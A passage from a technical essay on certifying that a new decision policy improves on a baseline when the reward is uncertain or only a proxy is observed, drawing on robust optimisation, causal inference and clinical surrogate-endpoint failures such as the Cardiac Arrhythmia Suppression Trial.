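With known dynamics and finitely many candidates $R_1,\dots,R_k$, the search is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that solvers handle efficiently. The unknowns are the new policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ and the guaranteed gain $g$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise } g \text{ subject to}\quad &\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu_b(s,a)\big)R_i(s,a)\ge g\quad\text{for each } i,\\ &\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\quad\text{for each } s,\\ &\mu(s,a)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

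Here $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $P$ the transition probabilities. The second line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it, which ensures that some policy can produce $\mu$. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ there. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) solves a programme of this form. The search is easier here than for the transition models of Petrik and colleagues because changing the reward does not change how often a policy visits each state.

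If the site has only logged data, it can run a high-confidence test on fresh data for each candidate reward and adopt the policy only if it passes every test. The tests need no Bonferroni correction, because a policy that is worse than the baseline under the true reward is also worse under at least one candidate, and it passes that candidate's test at most 5% of the time. This assumes that the true reward is in the set, and the 5% does not include the chance that it is not.

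### Why the baseline has to be in the comparison

A more common form of robustness maximises the lowest return itself, without subtracting the baseline's. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this worst-case return over a set of rewards. It can favour a policy that is worse than the baseline:

| | Return under A | Return under B | Lowest return | Smallest gain |
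|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative | 8 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Maximising the lowest return selects the alternative, which returns 2 less than the baseline if candidate A is the true reward. Maximising the smallest gain keeps the baseline.

The lowest return also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If we subtract 10 from every return under A, the baseline's lowest return becomes 0 and the alternative's becomes −2, so the comparison reverses even though A still ranks the two policies in the same order. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, conclude that "rewards need a reference point". Subtracting the baseline's return provides one, because any constant added to every return under a candidate cancels.

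Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, measure a policy's shortfall from the best policy for each candidate reward and minimise the largest shortfall. This avoids much of the pessimism of the lowest-return rule, but the chosen policy can be worse than the baseline. If the only options are the two policies in the table and mixtures of them, this method picks the alternative one third of the time. The shortfall is then 2/3 under either candidate, while the baseline's largest shortfall is 1. Under A, however, the mixture is worse than the baseline by 2/3.

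Multiplying a candidate by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it can change which gain is smallest. Suppose the editors multiply all the value scores by ten. The best policy then shows Misleading on 23% of visits and gains 0.71 in clicks and 0.07 in value, in the original units. If they multiply the click scores by ten instead, the best policy always shows Informative. Both policies beat the baseline under both candidates, since a positive gain is positive in any units. Someone therefore has to choose the scales, and that choice affects how the gains are divided between the candidates, but not whether a given policy improves under all of them.

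### Learning from a demonstrator

The baseline can also be a person. In apprenticeship learning, a program observes an expert doing a task and tries to do at least as well, even though nobody has written down the reward. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats this as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward under which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert.

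They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of $k$ known features, such as a car's speed and whether it has hit anything. The weights are unknown but nonnegative, and they sum to 1. Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst compared with the expert. After the last round, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random and follows it throughout.

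Let $V$ be the expected total reward without the factor $(1-\gamma)$, and measure $v^*$ in the same units. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the apprentice's policy $\pi$ and the expert's policy $\pi_E$ satisfy

$$V(\pi)\ge V(\pi_E)+v^*-\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For three features, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=5\%$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 1 on a scale from −10 to 10, about 4,450 rounds and 8,600 demonstrations are enough if other errors are negligible. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's average features. It therefore guaranteed that the apprentice would do almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly.

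Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a small driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Apprentice of the fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Apprentice of the bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

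The bad expert tried to hit other cars and leave the road. Its apprentice did better on all three features, so it outperformed the expert under any weighting of them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm exactly matched both experts' figures, including those for collisions.

These gains depend on knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad. Someone who is unsure about a feature can add its negative to the set of features. If every feature's negative is in the set, $v^*$ is zero and the apprentice copies the expert. On the news site, adding reversed clicks had the same effect.

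When $v^*$ is zero, the choice among equally safe policies still matters. Syed and colleagues compared their linear programme with the earlier iterative algorithm, using driving experts who were each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. No policy can beat such an expert on its best feature, so the certified gain is zero. The table shows average returns over 10,000 random sets of weights:

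| Expert's strength | Expert | Linear programme | Iterative algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The two methods have the same guarantee, and the linear programme was much faster in separate tests on grids, but it chooses badly between policies with the same smallest gain. On the news site with all three candidates, keeping the baseline has a smallest gain of 0. Showing Plain on 48% of visits and Informative on 52% also has a smallest gain of 0, since it leaves clicks and reversed clicks unchanged, but it raises value by 0.06. The site could find this policy with a second linear programme that maximises the average gain among the policies with the best smallest gain.

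### Giving the candidates probabilities

A single far-fetched candidate can reduce the certified gain to zero. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning for the worst possible reward is often too cautious. They start from a posterior distribution, which gives each reward function a probability in the light of the demonstrations. If $\Delta(\pi,R)$ is the policy's gain over the demonstrator under reward $R$, their method maximises

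$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[\Delta(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\Delta(\pi,R)].$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average gain over the worst part of the posterior, which is the worst 5% when $\alpha=0.95$. The user chooses $\lambda$ between 0, where only this tail counts, and 1, where only the overall average counts. For a finite sample of rewards, the problem is again a linear programme.

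Suppose the editors give value a probability of 70%, clicks 29% and reversed clicks 1%. The policy with 98% Informative gains 0.50 under value and clicks and loses 0.50 under reversed clicks. The worst 5% of the posterior consists of the 1% for reversed clicks and another 4% with a gain of 0.50, so the average there is

$$\frac{0.01\times(-0.50)+0.04\times0.50}{0.05}=0.30.$$

If this average is at least zero, the policy does at least as well as the baseline with a posterior probability of at least 95%. Here that probability is 99%. If the editors raised the probability of reversed clicks above 2.5%, the average for this policy would be negative.

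Brown and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with white and red cells of unknown cost, using a single demonstration that passed only through white cells. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior. With $\lambda=0$, the policy based on gains over the demonstrator avoided red cells, but with higher values of $\lambda$ it took shortcuts through them. A version based on absolute returns crossed one red cell even with $\lambda=0$. The policy from Syed and colleagues' linear programme also avoided red cells, but it matched the demonstrator's features so closely that it moved erratically and did not always finish quickly.

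The new method had better average and worst-case results than the linear programme and a method that ignores risk. Brown and colleagues measured these results on the same posterior that the method had optimised against. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but it doesn't test whether the posterior put enough weight on the true reward. They state that the method does not guarantee safety.

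*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to policy gradient training. According to the paper, comparing the policy with the demonstrator encourages it to imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and to improve on the demonstrator where it is not. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves an exact version of this for treatment decisions when the data only narrow each treatment effect to an interval. If the interval contains zero, the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline keeps the baseline's decision.

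### Choosing the set

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that the true reward may not be in the set. Syed and Schapire's theorem still applies if the true reward is within $\varepsilon_R$ of some weighted average of the features in every state, but the tolerance grows by $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term. For the policy with 98% Informative, which moves half of all visits from Plain to Informative, an error of at most $d$ per headline lowers the gain by at most $d$, so the certificate holds for any error below 0.50. But if readers value Plain above Informative, the policy does harm, and a set containing only clicks and value excludes that possibility.

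Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the true reward, but the guarantee may then certify no improvement. Syed and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each state-action pair has its own candidate that rewards only that pair. The apprentice then knows "essentially nothing" about which policies are better, they write. Any policy that differs from the baseline must visit some state-action pair less often, so it does worse under the candidate that rewards that pair.

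A wide set is particularly likely to block a change if the baseline always takes the same action in each state. Such a policy is at a corner of the solid of occupancy measures, so it is optimal for a range of rewards. If the news site had always shown Informative, including value in the set would rule out any certified gain. That would be correct if value were the true reward, but the site would miss an improvement if the true reward were clicks.

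A set that is both credible and useful needs evidence to exclude some rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get this evidence from the situations for which a designer chose the proxy. They assume that the proxy leads to good behaviour there, and treat its rewards elsewhere as uncertain. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot with only dirt, grass and a target in mind, and the robot later encounters lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the original setting, so the candidates give lava different values. Similarly, if the site's designers had considered only Plain and Informative when they chose clicks, the reward for Misleading would remain uncertain.

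In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, planning for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards made a robot enter lava less often than following the proxy literally. Finding the worst reward separately at each step worked better than finding one for the whole route, because a single sampled reward rarely captures the worst case for every type of terrain. The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work if no candidate is close to the true reward, as might happen if the robot described terrain only by its colour.

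People's comparisons can narrow the set too. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use records of people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. They keep every reward function that fits these preferences nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then maximise the smallest gain over a reference policy across this set. They need a reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true return is no lower than the reference policy's.

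The basic version of this theorem requires known dynamics and a class of reward functions that includes the true one. It also assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a known function of the difference in their true rewards. If people systematically prefer answers that merely look correct, more comparisons will narrow the set around the wrong reward. The optimisation is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest a more practical version that replaces the strict limit on the set with a penalty.

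Regan and Boutilier instead ask the user questions, such as whether the reward for a certain action is at least some number. They choose questions that could reduce the largest possible shortfall from the best policy, and they find that a good policy often requires only rough knowledge of the reward. On the news site, the policy with 98% Informative gains exactly half the difference in true value between Informative and Plain. If the editors can establish that Informative is worth at least 0.4 more than Plain, they know the gain is at least 0.2 without knowing what Misleading is worth.

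## Causal conditions for a proxy to carry the true outcome

Deploying a new policy is an intervention, so relying on a certificate involves two causal assumptions. The first is that each action's effect on the proxy reward can be estimated from the log. If something unrecorded influenced both past actions and past rewards, the certificate can be wrong even about the proxy. The second is that raising the proxy also raises the true reward. If the proxy rises but the true reward does not, a failure known as causal Goodhart, the certificate is correct but the policy may still do harm.

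### Confounded logs

Suppose the news site's editors choose by hand between Plain and Informative. They consider how important the story is, which the log does not record. In this variant of the example, clicks also depend on the story, and half of all visits are to big stories:

| | How often editors choose Informative | Clicks with Plain | Clicks with Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big stories | 80% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
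| Small stories | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |

Informative gets 0.2 fewer clicks than Plain on every story. But in the log, visits with Informative average 0.80 clicks and visits with Plain average 0.40, because the editors mostly gave Informative to stories that attract clicks anyway. Switching from always Plain to always Informative therefore appears to gain 0.40 clicks per visit, when it would lose 0.20. A larger log would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

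Confounding occurs when something missing from the records affects both the choice of action and the reward. Importance weighting rules this out by assuming ignorability, which requires that among cases that look the same in the records, the past choice of action is unrelated to the rewards that each action would have produced. The assumption holds by design if a program picks headlines at random with recorded probabilities. It is doubtful when people made the choices, since they usually know things that were not recorded. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that the data cannot verify ignorability, and that earlier work on safe policy improvement did not consider confounding.

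The main example is hormone replacement therapy. Observational data suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. In a randomised trial, heart disease was so much more common among the treated women that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

Kallus and Zhou put a limit on the confounding instead of assuming that there is none. Let $\tilde e$ be the probability of the recorded action given the recorded information, and let $e$ be its probability given also the outcome that the action would produce. They assume that

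$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

With $\Gamma=1$ there is no confounding. With $\Gamma=2$, the unrecorded information can at most double or halve the odds of the action.

The correct weight for a recorded case is $1/e$, which nobody can calculate, but the assumption limits it to a range. In the example, the editors chose each headline on half of all visits, so $\tilde e=0.5$, and with $\Gamma=4$ the weight lies between 1.25 and 5. For each policy, the method finds the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the baseline, then picks the policy whose worst case is best. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that the worst-case weights are quick to find when there are two actions. A computer sorts the cases and looks for a single cutoff, with the highest weights on one side and the lowest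 on the other.

These are the worst-case gains from replacing a baseline of always Plain with always Informative, given an unlimited log:

| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Worst-case gain in clicks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 2.67 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.20 |

The editors' habits correspond to $\Gamma=4$, because the odds that they choose Informative are four to one for big stories and one to four for small ones. At that value the worst case equals the true loss, so the method keeps Plain.

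Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's true loss relative to the baseline is at most its calculated worst-case loss plus an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem requires bounded outcomes, a minimum probability for every action and a policy class that is not too flexible. If the class includes the baseline, the calculated worst-case loss is never positive. In a case study built partly from the hormone data, policies learned by assuming no confounding did harm, while the robust method could improve on the baseline.

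The theorem also requires a large enough $\Gamma$, and an analyst cannot tell from the log how large that is. An analyst who assumed $\Gamma=2$ would certify a gain of 0.13 clicks when the true change is a loss of 0.20. Kallus and Zhou suggest comparing the unknown factor with recorded ones, for example by asking whether it could shift the odds as much as age does. The choice still rests on prior beliefs, as *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* acknowledges. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same kind of limit for decisions over many steps.

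### Instruments

Using an instrument avoids the need to guess $\Gamma$. An instrument is a variable that changes the action, is unrelated to the unrecorded factors, and affects the reward only through the action. Suppose the site gives a randomly chosen half of its editors a writing tool that leads them to write longer headlines. Comparing the two groups shows the overall effect of the changes the tool caused, but not how clicks respond to length in general.

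*Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments* (Lin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that even such limited information can identify a safe small change. Suppose half of the headlines are short and half are long. The tool lengthens short ones by two words and long ones by one, and average clicks rise by 0.5. If an extra word adds $g_1$ clicks to a short headline and $g_2$ to a long one, then $(2g_1+g_2)/2=0.5$. Many pairs fit this equation, including $g_1=1$ and $g_2=-1$, where lengthening long headlines reduces clicks.

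Among all the responses that fit, Lin and Syrgkanis pick the one with the smallest average squared slope, which here is $g_1=0.4$ and $g_2=0.2$. They then change each action in proportion to its slope. Lengthening short headlines by $0.4\epsilon$ words and long ones by $0.2\epsilon$ words changes average clicks by

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(0.4g_1+0.2g_2)}{2}=0.1\,\epsilon\,(2g_1+g_2)=0.1\,\epsilon,$$

whichever pair is true. In this simple case, the safe change has the same pattern as the one the tool caused.

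The general proof uses the fact that any mixture of two responses that fit the data also fits. Choosing the response with the smallest average squared value, which is more usual than choosing the one with the smallest average squared slope, can lead to a harmful change. If a flat response fits the data, the method keeps the status quo. The guarantee covers only small changes, and it fails if the instrument affects the reward in some other way.

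These methods can correct a wrong estimate of clicks, but they still take clicks as the goal.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although nobody had tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths. Eventually, more than 200,000 people a year took these drugs in the United States. Veeva's copy of the registry record for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* mentions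 a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to detect an effect on mortality.

The main trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. As *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, the investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. The drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, or 75%, and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to continue with an active drug or switch to a placebo. They followed them for ten months on average:

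| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the two drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. That was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

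The trial of moricizine continued separately, but it also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If we treat prescribing as a policy, the baseline is giving no drug, the proxy reward is fewer extra beats, and the true reward is survival. A certificate that the drugs improved the proxy would have been correct. The trial excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress, so it tested the proxy under favourable conditions. Randomisation also rules out the explanation that the treated patients were sicker to begin with.

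Fewer extra beats were also a correlated proxy, because untreated patients who had fewer of them were more likely to survive. But the bounds based on correlation do not apply, because the baseline never included the drugs.

### Other surrogates that failed

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Fleming and DeMets argue that correlation with that outcome is not enough to make a measurement a valid surrogate. The measurement may be a sign of the disease that plays no part in causing the outcome. The disease may also cause harm through several pathways, only one of which runs through the surrogate. When a surrogate fails to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome, they think the most plausible explanation is usually that the treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process.

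In a four-year osteoporosis trial with 202 women, for example, sodium fluoride increased the mineral density of the lower spine by 35%. But the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that the treatment had made bones denser but more brittle.

Surrogates can also miss real benefits. In a trial of children with a rare immune disorder, interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the two laboratory measures the investigators had originally planned to rely on.

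Fleming and DeMets also reviewed 16 major AIDS trials that used the count of CD4 immune cells as a surrogate. Treatment significantly improved the count in seven of the eight trials where it slowed progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. If those frequencies are typical, a significant improvement in the count should raise a 50% estimate that a new treatment works to only 54%.

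### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate has to be a measurement for which a test of whether the treatment has any effect is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main practical condition is that, once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment does not help to predict the true outcome. For a treatment $A$, a surrogate $S$ and a true outcome $Y$,

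$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S).$$

The surrogate must also help to predict the true outcome.

If extra beats had met this condition, patients with the same number of extra beats would have had the same risk of death with or without the drugs. Fewer extra beats would then have meant fewer deaths, so the trial's result shows that the condition did not hold.

Prentice's condition is strict, but it does not guarantee that a higher surrogate score is better. In the original headline example, suppose every visit produces exactly the number of clicks in the table. Clicks then meet the condition, because two clicks always correspond to a value of −1, whatever the policy. A policy that leaves the distribution of clicks unchanged also leaves the true value unchanged. But always showing Misleading raises clicks and lowers value, because more clicks do not always mean more value.

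### The surrogate paradox

A policy can raise the proxy and still worsen the true outcome, even if raising the proxy improves the true outcome on average. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed this in *Criteria for surrogate end points* for medical treatments, where the proxy is called a surrogate, and named it the "surrogate paradox". *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) explains that the paradox can occur even if the treatment works only through the surrogate.

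Suppose an extra click has a value of 1 for the 60% of a site's readers who find something they like, and −1 for the 40% who regret the lost time. Making everyone click once more would raise the average value by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The site then introduces notifications, and only the second group responds, each clicking once more. Average clicks rise by 0.4, and the average value falls by 0.4. Notifications increase clicks on average, and an extra click increases value on average, but the readers who click more because of the notifications are not the ones who benefit from clicking.

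This is one of three dangers that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed checking for, according to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. Another is that the treatment may do harm without going through the surrogate. The third is that the surrogate and the true outcome may be associated only because they share a cause. Judging how likely these dangers are is subjective and requires knowledge of the subject matter.

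*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists formal conditions that together exclude the paradox. Applied to an old and a new policy, they are:

- Under either policy, the chance of a true outcome above any given level never falls as the proxy score rises.
- For any threshold, the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to produce a proxy score above it.
- Among cases with the same proxy score, the chance of a true outcome above any given level is at least as high under the new policy.

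A safe policy improvement certificate covers only the average proxy score, so it does not fully establish even the condition on proxy scores. The other conditions concern the true outcome, including how it relates to the proxy under the new policy. A log of clicks from the old policy cannot show that relation.

### The surrogate index

Economists often want to know a programme's effect on earnings or employment many years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets for this purpose. An experiment records who received the programme and several short-term results, and a separate dataset records the same short-term results together with the long-term outcome. From the separate dataset they estimate the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term results $S$ and background characteristics $X$. This predicted outcome is the surrogate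 index. The programme's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the long-term outcome if three assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Condition on policies and rewards | How it could fail on the news site |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | The data show what the new policy does to the proxy | Editors chose headlines by a story's unrecorded importance |
| Surrogacy | The new policy affects the goal only through the proxy | A new page design annoys readers without changing their clicks |
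| Comparability | The relation between proxy and goal in the old data still holds under the new policy | The old data cover subscribers, and the new policy serves casual visitors |

For a one-off decision, we can write the index as $f(S,X)=\mathbb E[R\mid S,X]$, estimated from cases under old policies where someone measured the true reward. Under the assumptions,

$$J(\pi,R)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(S,X)\big].$$

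A site could therefore run a safe policy improvement method on $f$ instead of the raw proxy. A certificate of improvement in $f$ would then also certify an improvement in the true reward, provided that the confidence bound accounts for errors in estimating $f$.

With exact click numbers, the headline index is 0 for no clicks, 1 for one click and −1 for two. A method that maximises this index will always show the Informative headline. But to learn the −1, the site needs true values for some visits with the rare Misleading headline.

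Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job training programme with several sites and nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated the index from three other sites. The estimate based on the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data came close to the measured nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement.

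*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested policies as well as estimates, using 18 months of subscriber revenue. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, but a policy trained on a surrogate index did. This result favours predicting the true outcome over maximising an early proxy, but it comes from a single business, and the differences between policies were hard to measure precisely.

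The surrogacy assumption can fail even if the short-term results carry the programme's entire effect. If loyal readers both click more and stay subscribed longer, the old data will overstate how much an extra click improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and that a change might raise engagement while lowering retention. Recording more short-term results makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but it does not remove a hidden common cause.

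Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, study how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the same patient's true outcome. This depends on how each patient would have fared under the other treatment, which nobody observes. Their method therefore chooses the conversion from surrogate to outcome with the best worst-case prediction score over a set of possibilities for these unobserved results. That score is never negative, because ignoring the surrogate scores zero. If the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the conversion shrinks towards zero. The method still needs a trial that measured the true outcome under both treatments.

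### New kinds of intervention

Past trials can show that a surrogate worked for the treatments they tested, but not how a different treatment affects the true outcome through routes that bypass the surrogate. Prentice therefore defined surrogates relative to the treatments being compared. He wrote that a measure based on blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

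A surrogate that is reliable for one drug may be unreliable for a newer drug with the same purpose. Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for the effects of low-dose diuretics, because large trials had shown that these drugs also reduced strokes and heart attacks. They warned against using it for newer drugs such as calcium channel blockers, which one study had linked to more heart attacks. A later paper, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, examines checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Their effects on progression-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer getting worse, correlated at only 0.42 with their effects on overall survival.

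The news site would have the same problem if it started splitting stories over two pages. Suppose a story with the Plain headline then gets one click, for the second page, and the annoyance gives it a true value of −0.2:

| Policy | Clicks | Surrogate index from old data | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Informative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Misleading | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Always Plain, split over two pages | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |

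The index is correct for every policy that uses the old pages, no matter how the site mixes the headlines. It overrates the split pages by 1.2 because, on the old pages, one click meant that a reader had chosen an informative story. The index would pass any accuracy test on the old data, and a trial of split pages that recorded only clicks would not reveal the error either. Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy has no testable implications when no dataset contains both the treatment and the true outcome.

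A surrogate validated for one intervention can sometimes be used for similar ones. Prentice thought that a surrogate established for one breast cancer screening programme might serve for other programmes of the same type. Athey and colleagues propose a "library" of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of data predict the effects of many job training programmes, it is reasonable to use them for the next one. But a programme that paid employers to keep trainees on for exactly six quarters could score well on the same index without improving anyone's long-term prospects.

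Searching for higher proxy scores can make this problem more likely. Doctors and teachers usually choose interventions they expect to help, so past data mostly contain changes that someone thought would serve the goal. An algorithm that maximises clicks selects changes only by their clicks. If it can choose page designs as well as headlines, it can select any design that produces clicks, including ones that no editor would have tried.

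## Certifying improvement with measurements of the true objective

The surrogate index overrated the split pages because nobody had measured their true value. Suppose the site shows split pages on a few dozen visits and asks those readers what the story was worth to them. The answers average about −0.2, below the baseline's 0.46, so the site drops the design. Each answer is a true-reward label, a direct measurement or trusted judgement of the true reward for one observed case.

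High-confidence policy improvement works unchanged when its test uses true-reward labels instead of proxy rewards. The guarantee then applies to the true return $J(\pi,R)$.

The site can still use clicks to choose the candidate, as long as it settles on the candidate before collecting the labels. A bad proxy wastes labels on bad candidates, but each still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

### Labels needed to certify an average gain

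The reweighted policy that shows Plain on 26% of visits, Informative on 69% and Misleading on 5% has a true gain of 0.187. The true value of a single visit has a standard deviation of about 0.57. If the site knows the baseline's true return from long experience, a test at 95% one-sided confidence has an 80% chance of passing this policy with

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times0.57}{0.187}\right)^2\approx58$$

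labels. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a policy that is no better than the baseline, and the 0.842 limits the chance of missing a real gain. Half the gain would take four times as many labels.

If the site also has to measure the baseline, it needs about 109 labels for each policy. The formula assumes that the average label is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that true values lie between −1 and 1, would require about 250 labels.

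Clear cases need fewer labels. If a policy's true return is at least 0.46, at most 27% of its visits can have a value of −1, so the chance that three random visits all have that value is at most 2%. Three labels of −1 are therefore enough to reject always showing Misleading, which no number of recorded clicks could do. By the same reasoning, ten labels of 1 in a row are enough to certify always showing Informative.

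### Rare and severe harm

The test relies on a normal approximation, which can fail badly when the sample is small and a harm is rare but severe. Suppose the reweighted policy also causes a harm worth −5,000 on one visit in 10,000. This lowers its true return by 0.5 and turns the gain of 0.187 into a loss of 0.313. But a sample of 58 labels would include no case of this harm 99.4% of the time, so the test would still pass the policy in about 80% of trials.

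If an event has probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the probability after $n$ clean trials:

$$p\le\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) uses it to judge when a stream of data is unlikely to bring anything new.

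To rule out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 visits, the site needs about 30,000 trials without that harm. Even a policy with half that rate of harm would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. To show that harms worth −5,000 each do not cancel the whole gain of 0.187, the site would have to show that they occur less than about once in 27,000 visits, which takes some 80,000 visits without one.

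These calculations cover a harm that someone has already named. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a failure nobody has seen yet. Testers run the system on random inputs and record each failure, so they must be able to recognise one when it occurs. They calculate the bound from these records and stop testing when it falls below a threshold. With high probability, the bound holds at every stage of testing, so testers can check it as often as they like.

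### Using a cheap score without trusting it

Labels are costly, while clicks and ratings from an AI judge are nearly free. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Suppose a trial of the new policy includes $N$ visits with only a cheap score $f$, and $n$ other visits with both the score and a label. The estimate of the true return is

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-R_j).$$

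The average score over the $N$ visits is precise but may be biased, and the labelled visits provide an estimate of that bias. In expectation, the first term is the policy's average score and the second is that average minus the true return, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the true return, however poor the score is. For example, a judge that overrates every visit by 0.5 adds 0.5 to both terms, so their difference stays the same.

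The quality of the score affects only the number of labels needed. When $N$ is very large, that number depends on the variance of $f-R$ instead of $R$. If an AI judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the site needs about 16 labels for the reweighted policy instead of 58. But if it uses clicks as the score, it needs about 73, because the occasional error of 3 makes $f-R$ more variable than $R$.

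*PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by giving the score an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

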